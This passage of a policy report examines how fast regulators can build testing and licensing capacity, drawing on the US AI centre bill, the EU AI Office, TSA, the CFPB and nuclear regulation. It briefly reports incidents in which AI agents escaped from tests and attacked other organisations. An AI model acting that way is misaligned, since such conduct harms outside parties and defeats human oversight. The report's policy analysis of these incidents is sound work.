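The main bill for the centre is the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363. It would establish the centre in law, so that a future Commerce Secretary could not simply abolish it, and would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. The committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An earlier committee draft also set a three-month deadline for appointing a director and provided for a study of what further authority and funding the centre should have.

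The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, but the centre would receive none of it until Congress provided the money in a separate appropriations law. Even the full $20 million is less than both IFP's estimate for the limited version of the centre and the $27 million that the administration requested for 2027. IFP notes that officials prepared that request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5, which showed how good AI models had become at hacking.

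Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and offered two amendments, one to raise it to $100 million and one to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both, saying that nobody could yet know the right amounts. The committee's chairman and its senior Democrat both supported more money. Roll Call and FedScoop quote nobody arguing that the centre should stay small, but the higher figure did not make it into the bill. More time might well have helped, since a proper estimate of the centre's needs would have answered Obernolte's objection.

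OpenAI also asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding and support. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, wrote to ask the White House to make sure the centre had the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

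The election on 3 November improved the centre's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. A new House caucus on AI safety, led by members of both parties, has more than two dozen members. Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants NIST to develop enforceable safety standards, which would give the centre's technical work legal force for the first time.

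Some of the winners want to go further or build something else. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI development on the first day of the new Congress. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA review new models. Even if Congress agrees that models need testing, it could spend a long time arguing over who should do it.

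Trump can also veto whatever they agree on. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this as a chance for light regulation that addresses the main concerns without holding back innovation. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts that many proposals will fail before the 2028 elections unless they have bipartisan support or are part of a bill Congress must pass, such as an appropriations bill.

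A larger budget for the centre has better prospects than most other AI proposals. Money for it can go into an appropriations act, both parties have asked for more, and the president's science director told Congress that the centre would benefit. An increase to between $20 million and $100 million looks quite possible in 2027. That would pay for engineers, but the current administration will control the centre until January 2029. A deadline for appointing a director would not by itself stop the White House from dismissing that director four days later.

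## The EU AI Office: from law to power of inspection

The European Union has the legal powers that the British and American testing bodies lack. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), has been able to demand information from frontier AI developers, test their models and fine them. Unlike Britain, the EU wrote the law first and built up its staff afterwards. Its timetable therefore gives some idea of how long it takes to establish legal powers, and whether regulators prepare well when given a long time before those powers take effect.

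### From the proposal to the first questions

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers of the most advanced models, which roughly correspond to frontier AI, have extra duties because these models could cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or loss of human control.

| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
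| Commission proposes the AI Act | April 2021 | |
| Parliament and member states reach political agreement | December 2023 | About 32 months |
| AI Office due to start work | 16 June 2024 | About 6 months |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 46 days |
| Experts finish the code of practice for general-purpose models | July 2025 | About 11 months |
| Duties for these models begin | 2 August 2025 | About 3 weeks |
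| Commission gains enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | 12 months |
| First information requests | 24 August 2026 | 22 days |
| Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | 6 November 2026 | 74 days |

The EU took about 32 months to agree on the law, and about 32 more passed before the Commission could enforce it against these models. A six-month pause would have covered less than a fifth of either period.

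Some of the slowness was useful. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and negotiators added them after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A law passed within a year of the proposal would not have covered the models that now worry governments most.

The AI Office sent two sets of first requests. One asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office. The date of the requests comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday.

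In October, newspapers reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in November that the Office had sent both companies more questions because it still lacked an overall picture of the incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press, and she thought developers did not always know what their agents were doing. More than five and a half years after the proposal, the Commission had sent the companies only information requests, and Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step.

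### What the Commission can do to a developer

The Commission normally first asks for documents and other evidence that a developer is complying. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. It can also order corrective measures and restrict a model's access to the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

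Mondaq describes the first requests to model developers as legally binding, although their title, "Simple request for information", makes them sound optional. For some AI products, a company may indeed ignore a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer.

These powers do not amount to licensing, because a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model. It is unclear how far they apply before release. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate unreleased models, but Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers argue the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official answered that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case.

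On that reading, the Office can act after an escape but has little power to prevent one. The British institute regularly tests unreleased models with the companies' consent, so as long as the companies cooperate, it may see more of a new model than the EU can demand.

### 145 staff, about half in the enforcement units

The AI Office has grown steadily but has repeatedly fallen behind its own plans.

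| Date | Staff planned or reported |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Plan for about 100, including 20 transferred from within the Commission |
| May 2024 | Plan for more than 140 |
| Early 2025 | About 85, with about 30 working on the AI Act |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125, with 35 more planned by the end of the year |
| July 2026 | 145, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety |

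Euronews (2024) reported that the first plan came with no extra money in the EU's multi-year budget. In May 2024, the Commission expected the Office to have more than 140 staff when it opened that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office took about two years to reach that size. The figure for early 2025 comes from a critical appeal in European Business Review, and the latest figures come from a Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

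From early 2025 to July 2026 the Office added about 60 people, or roughly three and a half a month. That is slightly faster than the British institute's growth, but the British figure counts only technical staff, while the EU figure includes lawyers, administrators and people who promote AI research. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen said, in a parliamentary reply, that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If so, the unit has between 20 and 40 technical people, compared with more than 100 in Britain.

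Pay is one reason the Office has struggled to hire. Advertised salaries in 2025 ran from about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The top of that range is well below the British ceiling of £145,000. Hiring also took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and the Office faces pressure to balance nationalities. At least two people left for the British institute in 2025.

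Senior posts at the AI Office stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit still had no permanent head in autumn 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until around the start of August 2026.

More time would help with slow hiring, but it would not change the pay scales or the citizenship rule. The contracts on offer are also short. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invites applications for about 40 posts during 2027, subject to budget negotiations. The posts are in the two highest of the EU's four grades for contract staff, on one-year contracts that the Office can extend to six years in total. Candidates need a second EU language and must pass a standard computer-based test. Only one of the four job profiles is for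 technology specialists, and the others are for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals.

### New posts for new duties

When enforcement began, the Commission had proposed 38 more posts at the Office to monitor AI companies, but they still depended on the 2027 budget. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the 38 people were joining the Office.

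The 38 new posts are also mainly for different work. The figure comes from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would have the Office supervise many AI products as well as the models underneath them, and run a sandbox in which companies test new products under official supervision. The Commission estimated that these tasks needed the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. It could move 15 from other work, and the other 38 would be new. It wrote that its existing staff were already fully occupied.

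The Commission budgeted for the new team from mid-2026 but, according to its recruitment notice, expects staff to arrive during 2027. Cost does not seem to explain the delay. The proposal sets aside about €4.9 million for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts in 2027. That is roughly €101,000 each, about a third of what IFP allows for an American employee, including overheads.

The Office's work keeps growing. On 2 December 2026 it became one of the enforcers of an EU ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

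The Office can probably question dozens of companies at once, since that mostly takes lawyers and case handlers. Testing every advanced model in depth would take many more engineers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, counts only about 35 people working on enforcement and wants them to focus on the few developers with the most capable models. That seems sensible, though a dangerous model from a smaller company might then get little attention.

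### Using outside experts

The Office can make up for part of the shortage with outside experts. In June 2026 the European Commission announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts with two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the Office and national authorities on general-purpose models, and under the Act it can alert the Commission to a systemic risk. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss the agent incidents, and Punto Informatico reports that the Office drew on the panel's advice for questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

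The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Virkkunen said developers of the most advanced models must also have outside experts test them, so the companies pay for some of the testing. The 2025 proposal has a similar arrangement, in which the Commission could hand pre-market checks of certain high-risk products to approved private or public assessment bodies, and the developer would pay those bodies directly.

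Outside testers can earn more than EU pay scales allow, and some need not be EU citizens. A regulator could find such people faster than it could recruit them as staff. But the Office's own staff still have to decide what to test and judge the quality of the work, especially when the developer has chosen and paid the tester.

### Did the long phase-in help?

Mätzler thinks developers had time to prepare. He writes that supervision was very cooperative before August 2026, and that companies could work out which rules applied to them, write the required documents and sign the voluntary code of practice. His firm sells help with this work, so he has an interest in companies taking it seriously. The Office evidently prepared too, since it would have struggled to send detailed questions to more than 30 companies within 22 days if it had not already checked what they had published.

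Much of the preparation, however, came close to a deadline. The Commission appointed the scientific panel two months before enforcement began, and the lead adviser and the tools for complaints and whistleblowers followed around the start date. Euronews (2025) reported that the code of practice missed its deadline of 2 May 2025, partly because participants asked for longer consultations. It appeared about three weeks before the duties began. The deadlines may have done more than the preparation time to get the work finished. A pause that lasted until regulators declared themselves ready would lack that pressure.

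The technology also changed a good deal while the Office prepared. When negotiators settled the text in December 2023, the leading models were chatbots. By July 2026, hundreds of agents were working together to break into a company. Rules that begin when a model reaches the market work fairly well for chatbots but badly for models that can do damage during testing.

The law's definition of the most advanced models may also be out of date. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if developers use more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called this threshold outdated and wanted a higher one, according to Euronews (2025). A higher threshold would free some companies from the extra duties. But better algorithms can make a model dangerous with less computing, so a higher threshold could miss some dangerous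 models.

A pause in development while the AI Act was being phased in would have kept the technology closer to what the law describes. This is probably the strongest argument for a pause in the European case, since the Office had a law and a growing staff and could have put the time to use. The Office would still have had to learn about agents once development resumed.

### The postponed rules for high-risk AI

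The EU has also run something close to an experiment in giving regulators more time. The AI Act's "high-risk" rules depend on what an AI system is used for, such as deciding who gets a loan, rather than on how capable the underlying model is. They cover areas including data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force, and those for AI in regulated products a year later.

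In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. There had been two years of notice, but member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would assess products, and the technical standards were not ready.

The Commission originally wanted the new start dates to fall six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than two final dates. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Ireland preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty. Flexible dates could also let companies that help write the standards delay the rules by working slowly.

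The delay moved most of the rules to 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028, twelve months later than planned. Parliament approved the delay on 16 June 2026, just under seven months after it was proposed, according to dates from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The EU took more than three years to pass the original Act.

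The early signs are mixed at best. Member states were supposed to name their authorities by August 2025, but in early 2026 Germany was suggesting a later deadline, and Ireland wanted the other states to consider that or a grace period before the European Commission took late countries to court. When enforcement of the other rules began in August 2026, the Commission was still stressing that member states had to designate their authorities properly and give them enough resources (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

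The extra time began only in August 2026, so it is too early to say that governments have wasted it. It will probably help more with writing standards than with naming authorities. Engineers and companies need months to agree on how to measure whether an AI system is accurate or robust, but a government that has not named an authority a year after the deadline mostly needs to choose one and fund it.

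## Two agencies built at speed: US airport security and consumer finance

The public bodies that test frontier AI have added three or four people a month at most, but that may only reflect their budgets and pay scales. Two American agencies show how fast a government can build an agency when the legislature passes a law and provides a large budget at the start. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and gave it a year to replace private screeners at the country's airports with federal ones. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in July 2010, after the financial crisis, and the bureau opened a year later. Both agencies hired while people kept flying and borrowing, without the benefit of a pause.

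| Months after the law | TSA | CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 employees | |
| 2 to 5 | | 58 employees |
| 8 | About 4,000 passenger screeners | |
| 12 | More than 44,000 passenger screeners | Almost 500 employees |
| 13 to 14 | 56,267 passenger and baggage screeners hired | 663 employees |
| 18 | 53,505 screeners | |
| 26 | | 970 employees |
| 28 | | 1,014 employees |

Most of TSA's growth came in the last few months before its November 2002 deadline. In August, Stefani told Congress that the next 30 days would be crucial (*Progress in Implementing Provisions of the Aviation and Transportation Security Act*, 2002). TSA hired more than 22,000 screeners that month (Government Executive, *Transportation agency hires thousands of screeners*, 2002) and met the deadline at 429 airports (Government Executive, *Transportation agency hires 44,000 screeners; union aims for them*, 2002). The CFPB's later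 figures come from its own reports, as relayed by HousingWire and Inside Mortgage Finance (*CFPB Staff Levels Jump 46 Percent, Bureau's Financial Report Reveals*).

Six months after its law passed, each agency was still preparing to hire in bulk. TSA gave its recruitment contractor a schedule of airports only in the seventh month, which was also when the bureau could first hire under its own legal authority. A six-month pause that began the day either law passed would have ended before the agency had many staff.

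### Airport screeners within a year

TSA borrowed executives from companies and other agencies, and contracted out most of the recruitment. The cost grew enormously, according to *Review of the Transportation Security Administration's Management Controls* (2005), a report by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security, which had taken over TSA in 2003.

In February 2002 TSA hired a testing company, NCS Pearson, for up to $104 million, and eventually paid $741 million. The company expected to assess about 35,000 applicants at its existing offices and find 30,000 screeners among them. Within a month, TSA told it to open about 150 temporary centres near airports instead, without working out what they would cost. TSA then nearly doubled the number of screeners it wanted, and so many applicants failed that the company had to assess almost six people for each one hired.

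Much of the increase came from the number of qualified candidates the company found, about 129,000, including a reserve for later vacancies. But the cost of each qualified candidate also rose, from roughly $3,500 to $5,700. One assessment centre, at a resort and spa in Telluride, Colorado, cost about $1.7 million, or nearly $11,000 for each person assessed. When the contract began, TSA had only one contracting officer, who was also responsible for many other large contracts. Auditors later found that $298 million of the company's costs lacked adequate documentation.

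TSA contracted out its computer services too. Route Fifty's *TSA at odds with DHS IG over audit* (2006) reports that a start-up contract with Unisys had cost $834 million by then, though some of the money went to other DHS programmes.

The background checks went worse than the recruitment. DHS OIG's *A Review of Background Checks for Federal Passenger and Baggage Screeners* (2004) found that the office running them had six people in July 2002, including a new director. The next month TSA began hiring about 5,000 screeners a week. It had planned to withhold each recruit's badge until someone had approved the fingerprint check. But the badge office could make only 200 badges a day, so TSA let airports issue their own, and people went to work before their checks were complete. In a sample of 193 screeners, about two-thirds had started before anyone evaluated their fingerprint results.

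In February 2003 TSA staff collected more than 500 boxes of papers from NCS Pearson and found background forms that the company had never submitted for over 20,000 screeners. TSA also dismissed people by mistake. It reinstated 129 of the 309 screeners who challenged their dismissal that year.

Congress had exempted TSA from many federal personnel rules. The exemption did little to help the office doing the checks hire, because the specialists it needed found the type of appointment TSA could offer less attractive. TSA cleared most of the backlog by 1 October 2003, the deadline a House subcommittee had set in June.

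More time would have helped TSA. The inspector general found that it started hiring contractors before it knew how many screeners it needed or whether it could pay for them. This is better evidence for a pause than anything in the British or American AI cases, because TSA had a firm mandate and still ran short of time. However, TSA hired most of its screeners in the few months before one deadline and finished checking them under another, so the deadlines may have mattered as much as the amount of time, as they may have at the EU's AI Office.

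### A bureau without a director

The Treasury was planning the consumer bureau before the law passed. In May 2010, two months earlier, it commissioned a study of how earlier federal agencies had started or merged, and by July it had a plan for the bureau. The Federal Reserve and Treasury OIGs' *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011) found the planning appropriate. A government that wants to regulate AI could do this work at little cost before it passes a law or a pause begins.

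The bureau also had dependable funding because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, rather than from annual appropriations by Congress. Richard Cordray, its first director, told Congress that its funding for fiscal 2011 was capped at 10 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses (Cordray, 2012). Officials made their first request, for $18.4 million, three weeks after the law passed (Thorson and Coleman, 2011). By late June 2011 they had asked for more than $135 million.

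CFPB's *Budget in Brief* (2012) estimated a fiscal 2013 budget of $447.7 million for the equivalent of 1,359 full-time employees. That is about $329,000 per employee, close to the $350,000 that IFP assumed for the American AI centre, though the CFPB figure is in 2012 prices.

Congress did not give the bureau direct-hire authority, but it required pay comparable to the Federal Reserve's. According to CFPB's *Developing our human capital* (2011), the bureau had to set up pay and hiring systems before it could use its own authority. It could also take staff from six agencies whose consumer work it was inheriting. More than 1,300 people there expressed interest, and about 200 had accepted offers by opening day. To save time, the bureau used the Treasury's financial and computer systems and planned to keep its bank supervision records on another regulator's system until it had its own.

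This approach produced better-kept accounts than TSA's. GAO, the audit office of Congress, approved the bureau's first-year financial statements and found its financial controls effective. The bureau's task was also far easier to control, because the bureau had fewer than 700 employees at the end of that period.

The serious delay was political. The bureau opened with almost 500 staff but no director. Until it had one, the Treasury secretary could use the powers the bureau had inherited, such as examining banks with assets above $10 billion, but nobody could use most of its new powers, including supervising nonbank lenders such as payday lenders.

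Senate Republicans blocked Cordray's confirmation, so President Barack Obama appointed him during a Senate recess on 4 January 2012, five and a half months after the bureau opened. The bureau then announced its programme for supervising nonbank lenders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Early Agenda of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*. More time to recruit would not have shortened this delay. An AI law that gives licensing powers to a single director could likewise leave a fully staffed regulator unable to use them during a pause if the post is vacant.

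### What slows a new agency down

Background checks delay every recruit, even when an agency runs many at once. The main federal check on TSA's screeners was supposed to take 45 to 70 days, but the median in the inspector general's sample was 86 days. Investigations for top-secret access took about 120 days. TSA let people start work before their checks were finished. An AI regulator could hardly do that with staff who handle unreleased models or classified tests.

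Recruits also need experienced people to teach them. TSA sent 2,000 on-the-job trainers around the country, and they spent more than 217,000 nights in hotels, according to Government Executive's *Security Sweep* (2003). The consumer bureau relied more on recruits who already knew the work. By late 2012, more than half of its staff had come from other federal bodies, including financial regulators. An AI regulator could draw far fewer trained officials from existing agencies.

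An agency also has to keep hiring after the first rush. Berrick (2004), in *Aviation Security*, reported that an average of 14 percent of TSA's screeners left each year, and between 15 and 36 percent at eight large airports. At 14 percent, a force of 45,000 needs 6,300 replacements a year to stay the same size. Some airport security directors waited months for a new round of recruitment, and one thought screeners had grown complacent because they knew he had too few staff to dismiss them.

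Senior posts are also slow to fill. A month before opening, the consumer bureau had filled 19 of its 35 posts at assistant director level. TSA's borrowed executives knew how to run large private projects but had little or no experience with federal contracting.

A lack of buildings or equipment can delay staff who are ready to start. TSA could not settle its hiring schedule until it had redesigned checkpoints and decided how many baggage-screening machines each airport would get. More than two years after its creation, it had installed fast internet connections at only 71 airport locations, so many screeners could not easily use its online courses. An AI regulator would need secure computers and a way to run companies' models on them. It could buy the computers and negotiate access to the models while it was still hiring.

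### A simple growth model

A small calculation shows how training and departures limit growth. It is only illustrative and does not estimate any real agency's future size. Suppose each experienced employee can absorb *k* recruits a year, which means training them while still doing other work, and that a share *a* of staff leaves each year. If recruits count as experienced after one year, staff grow each year by a factor of 1 + *k* − *a*. After *t* years, an agency that started with 20 people has

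20 × (1 + *k* − *a*)<sup>*t*</sup>

With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.15, the factor is 1.85. The agency has 37 people after one year, about 68 after two and about 127 after three. Other values give very different results:

| Recruits absorbed per experienced employee (*k*) | Staff after three years if 15% leave each year | Staff after three years if 30% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 49 | 35 |
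| 1 | 127 | 98 |
| 2 | 463 | 394 |

Halving *k* from 1 to 0.5 does more damage than doubling the share who leave. In the worst case, the agency shrinks because its experienced staff cannot train replacements as fast as people leave.

The timing of a pause also matters in the model. With *k* = 1 and *a* = 0.15, an agency of 20 people would gain about seven in six months, while an agency of 200 would gain about 72. A pause therefore helps a regulator much more if it already exists, which favours the employees' 2026 plan to build the tools first over the 2023 letter's plan to pause first.

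*k* can vary. Contractors did most of TSA's recruiting and outsiders helped with the training, so its growth from 12 people to more than 56,000 does not mean that each employee absorbed thousands of recruits. The consumer bureau grew more than elevenfold in nine months, partly by taking trained people from other agencies. It grew by 46 percent in the following year, which fits the model if *k* is about 0.6 and 15 percent of staff leave.

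The model also leaves out money. It predicts that hiring will speed up as staff numbers rise, but Britain's AI Security Institute has grown at a fairly steady pace, which suggests that its budget or the supply of suitable candidates limits its growth more than its ability to train recruits does. *k* hardly matters for the American AI centre, because it lacks the money to hire.

For skilled work, the most doubtful assumption is that a recruit can train others after a year. If each year's recruits spend all of the next year still learning, the agency of 20 grows to about 73 people after three years instead of 127, and only about 41 of them are experienced.

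### Trained in weeks or in years

Headcount is a reasonable first measure for airport screeners because they can start work soon after being hired. The law required at least 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours of training on the job, about two and a half weeks of full-time work. But filling the posts did not ensure that screeners found weapons. Roth (2016), in *Examining Management Practices and Misconduct at TSA*, told Congress that his office had carried out eight audits using undercover testers since 2004, and called the results from the summer of 2015 troubling. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*, the Department of Homeland Security's watchdog has since found serious weaknesses in screening again, and TSA had not responded five months later.

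Bank examiners take much longer to train, because they have to judge whether a company's products and records comply with the law. The consumer bureau had plenty of staff before it had enough people who could lead an examination. In 2014, according to JD Supra, the Federal Reserve's inspector general told the bureau to finish its reports sooner and reduce its backlog of unissued ones. The bureau introduced a formal programme for qualifying examiners that year, three years after it opened.

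The inspector general later found that managers had allowed, and even encouraged, some examiners to enter the qualification process before they were ready, because they needed qualified people to lead examinations (quoted in American Banker). Federal Reserve OIG (2017) reported that on-the-job training also varied between regions. Federal Reserve OIG (2024) found that trainees still had unequal opportunities to take part in examinations and uneven support from mentors.

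People who evaluate frontier AI are much closer to examiners than to airport screeners. They have to design tests for abilities that nobody has measured, and notice when a model passes a test for the wrong reason. A short course could teach someone to run an existing test, but interpreting a surprising result takes experience with several models. During a pause, trainees could practise on existing models without a queue of new releases to examine. Managers would have less reason to promote trainees early, so the case for a pause is fairly strong for this kind of training.

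### Losing capacity

The consumer bureau also lost capacity faster than it had gained it. Its first setback was a hiring freeze from 2017 to 2019. According to an inspector general's report quoted in Collection Advisor, the freeze and staff turnover left the team that checked the quality of examinations without updated formal guidance.

A much larger cutback began in February 2025, when the Trump administration's acting head of the bureau told staff to stop nearly all work. In April the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked them. That July Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses. The court fight over the dismissals continued into 2026.

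The bureau took more than two years to reach 1,000 employees, and its leaders later tried to dismiss more than that in a single round of notices. Its protected funding did not prevent this, because Congress could change the cap on it and the president could replace the bureau's leaders. Annual appropriations are no safer. In 2026, TSA's staff went 40 days without pay after Congress failed to fund their department, according to CBS News. Examiners take years to train, so a pause long enough to produce experienced AI inspectors could easily outlast the government that hired them.

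## US nuclear and drug regulators: how long licensing took to mature

Bank examiners take years to train, but older agencies had worked out how to examine a bank long before the consumer bureau opened. The regulator of a new technology also has to work out what to check. US regulators had to do this for nuclear reactors and medicines. A company now needs a federal licence or approval before it can run a reactor or sell a new drug. Both regulators began work quickly but took decades to mature.

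A mature licensing regulator has four observable features. It can refuse permission and has no duty to promote the industry. It has written technical criteria, so applicants know what they must prove. It has enough trained reviewers for the applications it receives. Its decisions are predictable in outcome and timing.

### Reactor permits before reactor standards

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made atomic energy a government monopoly, barred private reactors and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which worked mainly on weapons. A second act, in 1954, allowed private reactors and gave the AEC three jobs: making weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that these jobs proved incompatible inside one agency. Both men were historians at the AEC's successor, so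 they may favor it over the AEC.

The AEC soon had a regulatory staff, which drafted rules on radiation, nuclear fuel and the qualifications of reactor operators. A company needed a construction permit to build a plant and then an operating licence to run it. By August 1956, two years after the second act, the AEC was granting construction permits, although its radiation rules took effect only in 1957.

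The AEC had no general standards for reactor design yet. Engineers knew little about how radiation would affect reactor materials or how steel would hold up under stress, and companies were proposing several different designs. The AEC therefore judged each application separately, with a second opinion from a part-time panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The panel's chairman told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Seventy years later, Lifland describes decisions about blocking AI models in much the same way.

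That judgement soon came under pressure. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a much more complex design than earlier applicants had proposed, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The advisory panel reported privately that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional", and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy of the panel's report.

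Congress reacted within about a year. In 1957 it wrote the advisory panel into law, made the panel's reports on licensing cases public and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three changes, but the same bill included something it badly wanted, government-backed insurance for reactor owners.

Congress also considered creating a separate regulator at this point. The staff of its atomic energy committee advised against it, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. A shortage of skilled people thus helped delay the creation of an independent regulator by almost two decades.

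### Seven times the work, half as many staff again

In its first decade the AEC had few reactors to license. By 1962 companies had 14 in operation or under construction. Then manufacturers began selling complete plants at a fixed price, often at a loss, and orders rose sharply.

| Year | Reactors sold | Share of all new generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
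| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

According to Walker and Wellock, the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent. The caseload per employee therefore more than quadrupled. The average construction permit took about a year in 1965 and more than eighteen months by 1970. Utilities complained bitterly, and one executive compared licensing to the Spanish Inquisition. But review times grew much less than the caseload, so the staff must have become more productive, looked at each application less closely, or both.

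Reactors were also growing in size faster than anyone could learn from them. By the late 1960s manufacturers were selling plants of 800 to 1,000 megawatts, while those in operation produced 200 megawatts or less. A New Jersey utility ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963 and started it up in 1969. In those six years the AEC issued permits for 38 larger reactors.

Larger reactors created a new safety problem. If a reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel keeps producing heat and can melt. Engineers had relied on the containment building to hold in the radioactive material if that happened. But in October 1967, a task force that the AEC had set up at the advisory panel's urging reported that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment. The safety of large reactors now depended on emergency cooling systems that hardly anyone had tested.

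The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s. Weak management, a change of design and reduced funding kept delaying it, and the AEC moved money from safety research on existing designs to the fast breeder programme. When researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests in late 1970 and early 1971, steam pressure blocked the emergency water, about 90 percent of which escaped through the break that had caused the leak. Their simulated core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so nobody could say how far the results applied to real plants.

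The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet and published interim criteria in June 1971. Nuclear critics called for a halt to licensing and the closure of the 11 plants then running. The AEC instead held 135 days of hearings over a year and a half, starting in early 1972. The hearings produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript and led to only small, though important, changes to the criteria. The final rule came about seven years after the panel's first warnings in 1966.

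Broader standards took about as long. In the mid-1960s the AEC published draft general design criteria, which describe what any reactor's safety systems must be able to do. It adopted a final version in 1971, after it had approved much of the fleet the criteria were meant to govern.

The last step was to make the regulator independent. Critics had long said that one agency should not both promote and regulate nuclear power, but President Richard Nixon's reason for wanting a new agency was to speed up licensing after the 1973 Arab oil embargo. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975, more than twenty years after the act that opened the industry to companies.

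### The licensing halt after Three Mile Island

Four years later the NRC stopped issuing operating licences after an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979 a valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators could not tell clearly from their instruments what was happening, and cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted, but very little radioactive material left the site.

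This halt resembles the AI pause that advocates have in mind because it stopped new reactors from starting up while most existing ones kept running, unlike those in Japan after Fukushima. The regulator already had legal powers, staff and money, and the accident had drawn wide attention to it.

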